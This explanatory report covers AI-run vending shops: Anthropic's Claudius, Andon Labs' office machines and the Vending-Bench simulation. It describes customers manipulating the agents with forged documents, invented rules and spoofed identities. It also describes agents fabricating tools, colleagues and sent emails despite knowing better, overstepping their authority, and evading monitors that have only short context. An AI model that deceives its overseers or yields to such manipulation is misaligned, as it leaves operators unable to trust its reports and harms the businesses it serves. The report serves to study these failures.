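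The entry's description mentions zero prices, inappropriate purchases and losses greater than the initial budget, but not that the customers were trying to cause them. An automatic classifier then labeled the case as a lack of capability or robustness, caused mainly by the AI, unintentional, and occurring after deployment. These labels are defensible, since an agent that gives in to a forged PDF lacks robustness and Claudius presumably did not set out to lose money. But the reporters were deliberately trying to get free snacks, the deployment was a test, and both of the supposedly harmed parties had agreed to it. A researcher using the database to count how often agents fail in ordinary business would need to exclude this case, but could not tell that from the description.

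### Whether the Journal ran an advertisement

In *Prepare for That Stupid World*, published a day after the Journal's story, the engineer and science-fiction writer Ploum (2025) called the Journal's video "pure advertising" for both the newspaper and Anthropic. He argued that engineers had solved the problem of automatic vending nearly a century ago. In the newsroom, people still had to stock the shelves and customers still had to fetch their own drinks, so he thought the chatbot made the machine more expensive and less reliable without benefiting anyone. He expected viewers to conclude that "AI is not really good but funny, we must improve it", and to get used to AI everywhere, even where it was useless. His title comes from an Anthropic employee's remark near the end of the video that the best one can do is probably to prepare for that world. Ploum complained that none of the journalists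 seemed to care.

Ploum's post set off a long argument on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers. Y Combinator, which runs the forum, invested in Andon Labs, but the commenters are members of the public and many sided with Ploum. Several replied that he had misunderstood what Anthropic was testing. They argued that a red team looks for failures, so the test succeeds if the shop fails in informative ways, and that nobody was proposing to sell the system. Another commenter pointed out that Claudius replaced the machine's manager, not the machine. The commenter argued that no firm could afford to have a person stand beside each snack cabinet, asking what people want and adjusting the prices, but a model might do that cheaply.

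This second reply answers Ploum's objection about usefulness better than the first. It shows what an AI shopkeeper could be used for, but not that the benefit would exceed the cost, and Stern doesn't say how much the model cost to run. The reply about red teams explains why Anthropic would build a useless machine, but not why a newspaper should film one.

Others defended Stern's choice of subject. One commenter described her as a columnist who explains consumer technology to a general audience through silly set-ups, such as taking chatbots camping, rather than an aggressive reporter on the industry. That fits the Journal's description of her series, and it means the video is not an investigation of Anthropic.

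Some of Ploum's opponents conceded that Anthropic was seeking publicity. One called the offer to the Journal an obvious PR move to promote Anthropic's safety work. Another thought it produced potentially viral material for investors, and a third suspected that the company was preparing to go public. A company of Anthropic's size would have wanted the press coverage whether or not it planned to go public.

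Calling the story "pure advertising" goes too far. Neither Ploum nor the commenter who called the video "obviously sponsored content" produced evidence that Anthropic had paid for it, and Stern told her readers that the company had approached her and that its stress testers had designed the experiment. She also called the agents inadequate and easily distracted, which an advertisement would be unlikely to do. Still, the Journal and Anthropic probably coordinated, since they published on the same day, and both gained from the attention.

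Ploum's argument about normalisation is stronger. Stern herself wrote that having and accepting AI colleagues seemed closer than AI profits. In the Slack channel, Claudius had become "an oddly real presence" that people teased and worked with in small groups. Anthropic noticed that, for its own employees too, an AI-run business in the office had started to become "surprisingly normal". Neither observation shows that the video changed its viewers' minds, and Wilkins and Alvy came away more sceptical of AI agents.

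### A disaster and a road map

Stern saw the shop as "a complete disaster". Graham was judging it as a test and saw a list of things to fix on the way to more capable autonomous AI, so their verdicts conflict less than they seem to. He also expected that a model like Claudius would probably make people a lot of money one day.

However, Graham's verdict would have been hard to disprove, because a profit would have counted as evidence of a capable agent, while the loss counted as a guide to improving it. His claim of progress needs a comparison with earlier models, but the newsroom trial compared only two versions, and both ended up giving goods away. Graham also works for the company that sells the model, so his admission that it failed, which went against his employer's interest, deserves more trust than his forecast.

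FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), a short post on a data visualisation blog, assumed that Anthropic had known what would happen, which made the story a little less amusing. Anthropic surely expected some trouble, since its own employees had already talked the agent into selling at a loss. It is less clear whether Anthropic expected the supervised version to collapse within two weeks.

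One Hacker News commenter gave a reason to expect that. He compared a language model that takes customers' messages with a website that runs whatever code its visitors type in. He argued that filters will stop some attacks but one will eventually get through, so the limits have to come from outside the model and a person has to be able to shut it down. If he is right, Graham's list contains at least one item that better models won't fix. The newsroom result is compatible with both views. The newer model spotted the forged minutes, which looks like progress, but it gave in anyway.

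Andon Labs concluded that journalists are better red teamers than AI researchers. The reporters did manipulate the agent, but so had Anthropic's staff, who had been trying for months and were growing bored, while the reporters were new to it. Nobody counted attempts in either place. The compliment also suits everyone involved, because the agent's failure looks less bad if the attackers were exceptional. But Stern thought the forged document was obviously AI-generated, and Barry's rule was an unsupported assertion, so the attacks may not have required much skill.

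The start-up has the most direct commercial interest in the answer, because it builds companies for AI to run. In a June interview with Fortune (2026), its co-founder Lukas Petersson suggested that large firms build a "shadow copy" of themselves and let an AI run it alongside the real one, to see where it fails. He estimated that AI management was zero years away for a vending operation, two for a company like Walmart and five for health care. He saw regulation and physical unpredictability as the obstacles, not intelligence. He also conceded that an agent with a hundred parallel requests "gets a bit overwhelmed", a description that also fits Claudius, which had 70 journalists in its Slack channel.

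## Anthropic's own office shops, phase one and phase two

Claudius had been selling snacks to Anthropic's staff for about eight months when the newsroom shop opened in November 2025. The office shops are better evidence than the newsroom of how the agent handles ordinary trade, because customers placed many real orders as well as playing pranks, and Anthropic published some figures. In phase one, in spring 2025, Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and lost money. In phase two, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with more tools and an AI boss, and the shops gradually began to make money. Anthropic admits that the line between the phases is blurry because it kept changing the setup.

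### A month with a fridge and an iPad

The phase-one shop was a small fridge in the San Francisco office, with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for paying. The Decoder reproduced a chart of its net worth that covers 13 March to 17 April 2025. TIME, which saw the results before publication, reported that the shop began with $1,000 and ended the month with just under $800.

Backlund told Latent Space that he and Petersson had expected Claudius to study its sales data, reorder the snacks that sold well and try out new ones. Andon Labs hadn't designed it to take individual orders, but employees asked for specific things in Slack, and Claudius found them. Petersson had wanted it to behave like an entrepreneur, who might wait until five other people asked for a product before stocking it.

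Claudius was good at finding products. When somebody asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly located two sellers of Dutch goods. When an employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service in the Slack channel. Pre-orders were sensible for a shop with one fridge because they removed the guesswork about what would sell.

Claudius also turned down dangerous requests. The journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who spent months inside Anthropic for a February 2026 New Yorker article, described the shop in a Fresh Air radio interview, *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026). He said employees asked almost at once for fentanyl, methamphetamine, flails and broadswords, and Claudius was pretty good at refusing. Anthropic adds that the agent refused to explain how to make harmful substances. Claudius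 similarly refused to sell cigarettes during its first days in the newsroom. Anthropic trains all its models to refuse help with dangerous drugs, but it had not trained this one to turn down requests for discounts.

### Forty cubes of tungsten

One employee offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online in the United States. The shop would have made $85 before delivery costs, about two-fifths of what it lost that month. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. The offer may have been a joke, but Claudius could have tested it by asking for the money first.

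Another employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Colleagues joined in, and Claudius ordered about 40 cubes. It quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and it sold most of them at a loss. Lewis-Kraus reported that the cubes reduced Claudius's net worth by about 17 per cent in one day in April. If the shop was then worth about its original $1,000, the drop was about $170, most of the month's loss.

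The discounts were smaller but never stopped. Claudius handed out discount codes, let other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that Claudius often gave in to appeals to fairness, such as when a customer complained that a colleague had a code and they didn't. Others invented codes, and according to Lewis-Kraus, some employees claimed that Anthropic had given them a special influencer code. Logan Graham told CBS News that a member of his team got $200 out of Claudius by saying it had already promised a discount. CBS News doesn't date this, but it may have happened after phase one, since the whole reported loss for that phase was about $200.

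An employee eventually asked why Claudius offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. The discount amounted to a general price cut, and the shop would have had to set its list prices at least a third above cost to break even on discounted sales. Claudius replied, "You make an excellent point!" and announced that it would abolish the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

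Claudius rarely changed prices for ordinary reasons such as demand or competition. Anthropic found only one increase in response to high demand, when Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, went from $2.50 to $2.95. Claudius kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free. That mistake probably cost little, since unsold cans can be kept and sold later. A potentially worse mistake was telling customers, for a time, to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up. Anthropic doesn't report whether anybody sent money there.

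### The blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. Nobody by that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon, to sign its contract with Andon Labs. Lewis-Kraus reports that it also claimed to have phoned the company's main office, and that the chief executive replied that the company didn't have one.

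The next morning Claudius told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In one message, which TIME printed, it wrote that it was standing at the vending machine and would stay until 10:30. Employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius then tried several times to email Anthropic's security staff, though its email tool could not send real emails.

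The date seems to have ended the episode. After noticing that it was 1 April, Claudius recorded in its notes a meeting with security at which it was told that, as an April Fool's joke, somebody had modified it to believe it was human. Neither the meeting nor the joke had happened. Claudius gave this false explanation to puzzled colleagues and went back to selling snacks. It is unclear what would have ended the episode on another date.

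Anthropic doesn't know what set this off. It mentions that parts of the setup were deceptive, since Claudius was told to expect email but was really talking to people through Slack. Lewis-Kraus's reporting led him to think of the models as actors who improvise in whatever part they receive and pick up on very small cues. The system prompt contained some cues for a human part. It called Claudius the owner of the business and gave it a home office with a street address. But the same prompt told Claudius outright that it was "a digital agent", and as with the Moscow vending machine in the newsroom, having the correct information didn't prevent the mistake.

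Nothing suggests the episode cost the shop much. Anthropic was more concerned that if many businesses used agents built on similar models, the agents might go wrong at the same time and for the same reasons.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic would not have hired Claudius after phase one, but it blamed much of the failure on missing scaffolding and thought better tools and prompts could fix a good part of it. It also suggested that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", since an AI would only need to match human performance at a lower cost in some cases. Phase two tested whether better scaffolding would improve Claudius's performance.

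| Change | Trouble in phase one |
|---|---|
| Customer records | Claudius had little means of checking what it had promised, and to whom |
| Purchase costs shown with the stock | It sold goods for less than it had paid |
| A web browser | It quoted prices and delivery times without looking them up |
| Payment links | It could order goods before the customer had paid |
| Required checks before a quote | It answered at once, with low prices and hopeful delivery times |
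| Clothius, a merchandise agent | Staff wanted custom goods as well as snacks |
| Seymour Cash, a supervisor | It gave too many discounts and free items |

The customer records were kept in ordinary sales software that tracked customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. If somebody said that Claudius had promised them a discount, it could now check the records. The new stock list showed what each item had cost, so Claudius could see whether a price would lose money before agreeing to it. It could use the browser to check sellers' prices and delivery times. Payment links let it collect the money before it ordered anything, so the customer, not the shop, bore the risk of a joke order. The links may also have kept Claudius from inventing another Venmo account, although Anthropic doesn't mention this. Claudius could also set itself reminders and send out feedback forms.

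Claudius didn't have to use this information, so Anthropic also instructed it to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering any request for a new product. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both were more realistic. The shop used to give crisps away, but one employee complained in Slack about having just spent $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet. CBS News saw the message in November 2025 but doesn't say when it was posted.

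Clothius took over custom merchandise. It had its own tools for putting an image on a T-shirt, hat or pair of socks and ordering the result. Its best-selling custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's branding. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, which describes the charts in Anthropic's report, puts the ball's profit margin at over 40 per cent. Hats with the shop's own name, Vendings and Stuff, sold at a 50 per cent loss. Anthropic isn't entirely sure why they were so cheap.

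Clothius even made money on some kinds of tungsten cube. This became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave the logos itself. The turnaround was partly due to a human decision to buy equipment, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the machine's cost was deducted from the shop's profits.

### Seymour Cash at work

Anthropic gave the supervisor, Seymour, a tool for setting measurable goals, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents. In one message, Seymour congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75 and set a target of $15,000 for the quarter. It also required Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision and to keep margins at 50 per cent or more, which means charging at least twice what an item cost.

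The message contains a mistake. Seymour gave revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the amount still needed to reach $15,000 as $12,287.25, but the difference is $12,350.80. The $63.55 discrepancy is harmless in a pep talk, and the two figures may come from different moments, but it is still not ideal because Seymour was the one agent whose job was to watch the money.

After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. Graham told CBS News in November 2025 that the AI boss was the answer to the scams of the early days. Anthropic's report a month later was much less favourable. Seymour had refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer, but it had approved about eight times as many.

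Refunds tripled and store credits doubled as the agents found other ways to be generous. Suppose an item costs the shop $6 and sells for $10. A 20 per cent discount costs the shop $2 and still leaves a profit of $2. A full refund costs it $10 and leaves a loss of $6 if the customer keeps the item. At these invented prices, one extra refund cancels the savings from five avoided discounts. Anthropic doesn't publish how many discounts or refunds there were, so it is impossible to tell whether the shop gained overall from giving fewer discounts and more refunds. Some of the extra refunds may reflect extra sales. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive.

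Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour began as a strict boss who watched the margins but gradually became less strict. Claudius would reply that a customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Seymour would agree to an exception. After enough messages, the two agreed on whatever they were discussing.

Some of these conversations went on all night and stopped being about the shop. After one that lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes, Seymour announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and an infinite pipeline of business across four continents. Claudius called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement. The only concrete figure in the exchange was $527. When Andon Labs grouped the agents' messages by similarity of meaning, one group was labeled roughly as religious, existential and transhuman.

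Petersson guesses that the agents drifted from their instructions about profit because, after hours of talking only to each other, they had little except each other's messages in their context windows. Anthropic compared the chats to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" it had already described in its Claude 4 models. More forceful prompts eventually stopped the chats.

### Why a checklist did more than a boss

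Anthropic counts the required checks among its most useful changes and thinks Seymour may have been a hindrance. It describes the lesson as a rediscovery of bureaucracy. Procedures and checklists serve as institutional memory, so employees don't repeat earlier mistakes.

This is plausible given how the two worked. A price check gave Claudius a fact from outside the conversation, such as the $15 that a six-pack costs online, before it had offered anything. Seymour mostly received Claudius's summary of a customer's story, so it had no better information than Claudius. It also ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which made its second opinion less useful.

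Clothius ran in the same shop and did better, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear split between the two jobs. Clothius handled merchandise, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink, and neither had to argue the other out of a decision.

But the checks were only instructions in a prompt, not a minimum price enforced by the checkout software. They helped when Claudius was trying to quote a fair price and would otherwise have forgotten to look it up. A customer with a good enough story could presumably persuade it to ignore the price it had found, and people in the newsroom later showed how much such stories could persuade it to do.

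### Four hundred pounds of onions

A product engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree to sell a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor Seymour, the other agent, saw a problem. Seymour found two wholesalers, chose $0.65 a pound, the middle of a range from $0.50 to $0.80, and proposed a contract for 400 pounds, worth $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the shop and the engineer would then settle the difference between the market price and the fixed one.

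If onions rose to $0.80, the engineer would pay $320 for them and receive $60 from the shop. If they fell to $0.50, the engineer would pay $200 for them and $60 to the shop. Either way, the engineer would spend $260. The shop would be betting that the price would fall, without handling any onions.

Apart from the law, this was a poor bet. The shop charged no fee for taking on the engineer's risk. It could gain at most $260, if onions became free, but its possible loss had no limit. If onions had reached $2 a pound, it would have owed $540. Seymour called the idea "Brilliant!" and suggested using it for other bulk goods.

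Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans trading in contracts to buy or sell onions later at a price agreed now. Congress passed it after two traders cornered the onion market in Chicago. Seymour cancelled the deal and apologised for "the initial overreach".

Anthropic describes the act as banning exactly this kind of contract, but the ban, as it stands in the U.S. Code's *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts* (2024), covers only onion contracts made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", meaning an organised exchange. A private deal in an office Slack channel doesn't obviously fall under it, although other American rules on derivatives might have made it illegal.

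Cancelling was the right decision, since the onion rule was real and obeying it saved the shop from a bad contract. But Anthropic reports no sign that Seymour read the law before it gave in. It obeyed when an employee cited a rule, much as Claudius did in the newsroom when a reporter invented one.

### A security guard and a stolen election

The newer agents also mishandled matters that a human manager would know to leave alone. When an employee said that several people were taking things from the fridge without paying, Claudius first asked what they had taken so that it could message the thieves, though nobody had identified them. It then tried to hire the employee as its security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, Claudius wrote that the matter would need the CEO's approval.

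Claudius held a staff vote to choose Seymour's name, and an employee called Mihir proposed Big Dawg. A colleague claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to Big Mihir. Claudius lost track of what the vote was about and announced that Mihir was now chief executive.

According to Petersson, another voter in the same election convinced Claudius that Tim Cook, then head of Apple, had pledged the votes of all Apple's employees. The suggestion received 164,000 votes, and Claudius called this revolutionary for democracy.

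Accounts differ on how the human chief executive left office. Petersson said the chief executive resigned the next day, while Anthropic wrote that the project's overseers had to take control back. The Decoder reported that the vote stripped Seymour of control, but Seymour hadn't started the job yet. In every version, Claudius counted people's statements about votes instead of the votes themselves. Limiting each Slack account to one vote would have prevented both tricks. The forged board minutes later used in the newsroom exploited a similar weakness.

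### Where the profits came from

Anthropic's chart of weekly results shows heavy losses in April and May 2025. The Decoder reads it as showing a profit every week from October. Some of the worst weeks therefore came after 17 April, when the chart in the phase-one report ends. The early shop cost more than the $200 that TIME reported.

The autumn's steady weekly profits may have been smaller than the losses before them. In November 2025, after the profitable weeks had begun, Graham told CBS News that Claudius had "lost quite a bit of money". Anthropic also conceded in December that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular products.

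It is unclear from Anthropic's report whether the profits are what remained after paying for the models or for the people who stocked the shelves. On the $408.75 day that pleased Seymour, a 40 per cent margin would have been about $164. Six and a half hours of human help at a hypothetical wage of $25 an hour would have used that up.

The larger difficulty is that Anthropic changed so much at once. Between the bad spring and the good autumn, it replaced the model twice and added the tools, the checks and two more agents. It also put a second machine in San Francisco and opened shops in New York and London, and the chart combines the results from all of them. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, just before the unbroken run of profitable weeks, so the new model may explain improvement that the report attributes to procedures. With several shops running, Anthropic could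 have removed Seymour or the required checks from one of them for a month and compared the results, but it doesn't report having tried this.

Employees also lost interest in haggling and partly moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. If fewer people asked for discounts, discounts would have fallen with or without a supervisor. The newsroom was a rough test of this, because it had a similar setup but its customers weren't tired of haggling, and the shop was giving everything away again within about two weeks. The office profits probably depended to some extent on employees haggling less. Ordinary customers might well have been easier to deal with than either group.

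Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic and its contractor. Anthropic had little reason to invent the onions or the blazer, so its account of the failures is fairly reliable. Its claims of improvement need more support, because it published a chart but not the shop's financial accounts. Lewis-Kraus is the most independent source, and he agreed that nobody would call the first version a success. But Anthropic's press staff accompanied him in the building, and most of what he told Fresh Air about the shop matches the company's June 2025 report. His most useful addition is his figure for the day of the tungsten cubes.

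Later accounts of the office shops come from the founders of Andon Labs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Petersson as saying that after six months the machine was doing so well that it became "a bit boring", and that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better. Six months from March 2025 is September, which roughly fits the chart. No figures support the comparison with humans, and nobody seems to have tested a person with the same fridge and customers.

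Backlund told Latent Space in June 2026 that with a newer Sonnet model, Claudius was less likely to set prices too low, so it had less need of a strict boss. He said Claudius answered daily requests while Seymour ran new projects such as a mystery box. Seymour still had trouble getting Claudius to follow instructions. After Claudius completed the checkout that Seymour had told it to leave alone, Seymour wrote that this was the third time and that they would need to talk about Claudius's job.

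## What Andon Labs recorded at seven office machines

Anthropic's shops were among several that Andon Labs ran. Andon Labs' *Safety Report*, published on 28 August 2025, about three months before the newsroom shop opened, covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and firms close to the industry. Six language models had run them for more than 500 users, with total sales above $14,000, or roughly $2,000 a machine. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. Andon Labs found that the agents handled tools and small tasks well but planned badly over longer periods, and concluded that they were clearly not ready to manage businesses by themselves. That conclusion applied to the models of summer 2025, and Petersson gave Lichtenberg his much more favourable assessment nine months later.

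Some of Andon Labs' record probably overlaps with Anthropic's. In *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from 16 August 2025, the founders discussed machines at Anthropic and at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. One of the seven deployments had two agents for daily business and a third as chief executive, which matches Claudius, Clothius and Seymour Cash. The shop's name is less reliable evidence, because Anthropic wrote that Claudius chose "Vendings and Stuff", but an agent running on an OpenAI model used the same name.

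### How the company watched its agents

Andon Labs' staff read the agents' Slack messages, and with only seven machines they could check almost every exchange with a customer. But the agents also wrote out reasoning, gave commands to their tools and messaged each other, which produced far more text than the staff could read. In Slack alone, a false message could look like good service. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that an agent would tell a customer an order was on its way when it hadn't contacted the supplier.

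The company therefore had other language models watch the shopkeepers and report obvious misbehaviour as it happened. To save money, it showed these monitors only a short run of messages at a time. The runs overlapped so that neighbouring messages that made sense only together would not be split up. If each run held 20 messages and shared five with the next, for example, a monitor would see every question with the reply that followed it, but it could not compare a promise in message 10 with the message 200 that broke it. Andon Labs admitted that the monitors often couldn't tell whether an agent was telling the truth.

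To find problems that develop slowly, staff periodically exported the agents' histories and gave them to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. They split the histories into pieces as large as the model could take in, so it could connect events much further apart. But the agent had already acted by the time of this review, and the model could still miss a connection.

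Later research suggests that models often miss an agent's mistakes. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the records of failed agent tasks and asked each to find the earliest mistake responsible for the failure. The models picked the right step 20 to 31 per cent of the time, averaged over several sets of tasks. On the longest records, which averaged about 120 steps, none did better than 18 per cent. Finding the exact step is harder than noticing that an agent has lied, but these models had the advantage of being told that something had gone wrong.

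*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a case closer to a shop, an agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. In one batch of conversations, the model checking the agent caught two of the nine kinds of problem that human readers found. In another batch, it flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects. It did worse on problems that spanned more turns of a conversation.

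Neither study tested Andon Labs' monitors, and the company published no figures on how much the monitors missed. When Latent Space asked in June 2026 how the founders read through all their logs, Backlund said they were "probably missing some things".

Andon Labs also tried to learn the agents' goals. It asked them to reflect on their goals every day and gave them a place to write notes that it said nobody else could see, but staff and monitors read the notes. It also told reasoning models to summarise their reasoning. The company conceded that a more capable model might realise that people were reading the summaries and leave out its real motives.

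### Fifty thousand dollars of credit

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a Happy Hour in which everything cost $1. A customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark saw nothing he wanted in stock and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

Another customer, Ben, asked for 1,000 of those credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless because the shop would have been paid before supplying any goods. Ben told it to do the maths correctly. The agent then calculated that he would get $50,000 of credit for $1,000, since each credit was worth $50, and called this an incredible investment in the business.

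It then let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the $50,000 credit he was buying, so he paid no money of his own. After it also subtracted $13 for his other Happy Hour orders, he had $48,987 left to spend.

Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000, about three and a half times the reported sales of all seven machines. This was a debt, so its actual cost to the shop depended on how Ben used the credit. At normal prices, if goods cost the shop half of what it charged, the remaining credit would have cost it about $24,500. During Happy Hour, when a dollar bought any item, the credit could have cost far more.

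The agent subtracted correctly but treated credit as income, when credit is something the shop owes. A game also distracted it. A customer had asked it to put scores for trust and business in every message, and Ben got ten out of ten for both. The agent seemed to give these scores far higher priority than profit.

### A Cybertruck for a dollar

During what appears to be the same Happy Hour, a customer asked for a Tesla Cybertruck, a pickup truck that costs tens of thousands of dollars. The agent added it to the order for $1. The order also included three tungsten cubes for $3 in total and a $10 bundle, which brought the bill to $14.

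Somebody then asked the agent whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. The agent sent Andon Labs an urgent alert, estimating that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. The alert also listed "massive customer loyalty and trust" among the results and counted Ben's $1,000 as a cash injection, although Ben had paid with the shop's own credit. The agent eventually cancelled the Happy Hour orders.

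The agent could estimate the cost once somebody asked about it. Andon Labs found that reminders about profit, from its staff or from well-meaning customers, generally helped keep agents on track. Even with this and other help, the machines didn't make a meaningful profit.

Another customer pretended to have $1 million to spend on new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote an email asking MIT's computer science laboratory about licensing some, and described itself as a "B2B services company". A person at Andon Labs reviewed the email and stopped it.

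### Tools and colleagues that did not exist

Backlund asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it used Amazon. The agent described a script that logged into the company's account, filled a cart and left the last button for a person to press. It had no such tool. When Backlund asked for details, it gave a name for the tool and a list of inputs. He then accused it of lying and warned that Andon Labs might replace its model or shut it down. The agent promised to stop filling carts in advance, which still implied that it had been doing so.

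A different agent, running on OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, told Petersson that a four-person pricing team reviewed its prices. When he asked for their names, the agent noted in its reasoning that it didn't have any and should not fabricate real ones, but it then made up four names.

Petersson also asked an agent on this model for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent gave him an inspection date, a finding of no fire hazards and a link to a PDF, and said it had emailed him a copy. Its reasoning included the lines "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did."

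That is better evidence of deception than a false message alone, because the agent had written down the correct information just before telling Petersson the opposite. Nobody has published comparable evidence about the cash Claudius said it had left in the newsroom. Petersson's question assumed the document existed, which invites an agent to play along, but Backlund's question about Amazon was ordinary.

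The company's descriptions of such behaviour varied. In the August interview, Petersson summed up the monitoring results as "nothing concerning", while Backlund described an agent that had forged an order confirmation, emailed it to itself and forwarded it to them. The company's announcement on the forum LessWrong, *AI misbehaviour in the wild from Andon Labs safety report* (2025), used the phrase "deliberate deception". The safety report is more cautious and describes only a few cases as closer to intent. Timing may explain some of the difference, since OpenAI released both models in the first week of August, perhaps after the founders had recorded the interview.

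### Empires and apocalypses

The agents used their most extravagant language with each other. A customer suggested stocking gym membership cards. Before finding out what the gym would charge, one agent promised its chief executive, also an agent, a proposal within two hours and predicted more than $500 a month at "zero risk". The chief executive, which didn't know the gym's price either, called this an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION".

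On another occasion, customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs' staff paid by hand, and the staff did not respond for a while. After about half an hour, the chief executive described an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE CRISIS" in its reasoning. It also created many pointless notes and tasks in the same style. Andon Labs found that in extreme cases like this, agents stopped using their tools efficiently. But the company saw no agent act on such language by, for instance, refusing to be shut down or collecting sensitive information about customers.

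The safety report leaves out one likely cause. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that, in an experiment, the company had prompted a chief executive agent to build a "vending empire" and to be "evil" and super efficient. If this was the same agent, the company had supplied the word "empire". The prompt would not explain why the language grew wilder over time, which Andon Labs noticed in many of the models it tested.

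### MacBooks for five dollars

Andon Labs' software showed the agents only each Slack user's name. Some customers noticed this, copied an Andon Labs employee's profile, and convinced an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The shop never bought any, because a person still had to place the order.

Andon Labs classed this as a scaffolding failure, since the agent had little or no way to tell the two profiles apart. Showing it a unique ID for each account would have solved that problem. The agent also showed poor judgement, because $5 is far too low a price for a laptop even when the request comes from a real employee.

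The company decided to have a person oversee high-stakes actions until it trusted both the models and its own controls. In practice, people checked purchases and at least some emails. Nobody seems to have approved the Happy Hour prices or Ben's credit before the agent offered them, and the newsroom shop later lacked the same check.

### What the newsroom repeated

Andon Labs had seen most of the newsroom's failures in some form before Stern agreed to host a machine. Its agents had sold goods for next to nothing, obeyed people with no real authority and reported things they had not done. One had created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman, so the weakness that the forged board minutes exploited was already visible. Long's Soviet story took more than 140 messages, and Backlund had said in August that agents usually resisted a trick of one or two messages but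 that a story built up over ten or more always worked.

The newsroom case was worse in one way, because the agents there recognised a forgery and still gave in to it, which none of the August cases shows.

### Customers who enjoyed the game

On most days, people at each location made several attempts to trick the agent. Even two attempts a day at each of the seven machines would add up to about 420 a month. Andon Labs printed eight numbered examples and mentioned a few others, so its report shows what can go wrong but doesn't give a failure rate. The company welcomed the attempts as free safety testing and accepted that they made the experiment somewhat less realistic.

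Andon Labs' founders disagreed about how realistic the office machines were. Petersson thought a machine at an AI company was probably less realistic than a simulation without hostile customers. Backlund doubted this, because he thought people would try to mess with any agent they could chat with. Petersson replied that an ordinary machine would be different if nobody knew a language model was running it. He is probably right about a machine that only sells what is on the shelf, but the office agents took requests over Slack, so people could negotiate with them.

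The lack of profit is just as hard to interpret. Tricksters made the results worse and staff interventions improved them, so the results do not show how an agent working alone would do with ordinary customers.

Some of the failures involved no trickery, such as the chief executive's panic about refunds. Petersson also described an agent with about $1,600 in its account that tried to buy five items at roughly $500 each. When the payment failed for lack of money, it bought three, which left it with about $100.

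## Simulated shops: Vending-Bench and its successors

Andon Labs had built a simulated vending business before it ran a real one, so it could also test agents without tricksters or helpful staff. The suppliers, customers and drinks in a simulation are all software. Nobody can forge board minutes to get a free drink, and the company can run the same business again with a different model. The agents that ran simulated shops in 2026 made far more money than Claudius. They also had different faults, reportedly lying to suppliers, withholding refunds and fixing prices with rivals.

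### The first Vending-Bench

The original simulation, described in Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), gave a model $500 and a twelve-slot machine that cost $2 a day. The model searched the web for wholesalers and emailed them. If the address belonged to a real company, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a reply based on facts about that company. A second agent stood in for human staff and did the simulated physical work, such as filling the machine and collecting cash.

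A formula simulated the customers. For each product, GPT-4o set a reference price, the usual sales at that price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. If a soda had a reference price of $2, usual sales of ten a day and an elasticity of 1.5, raising its price by 10 per cent to $2.20 would cut sales by 15 per cent, to 8.5 a day. The program then adjusted the result for the weekday, season, weather and variety on offer, and added random noise.

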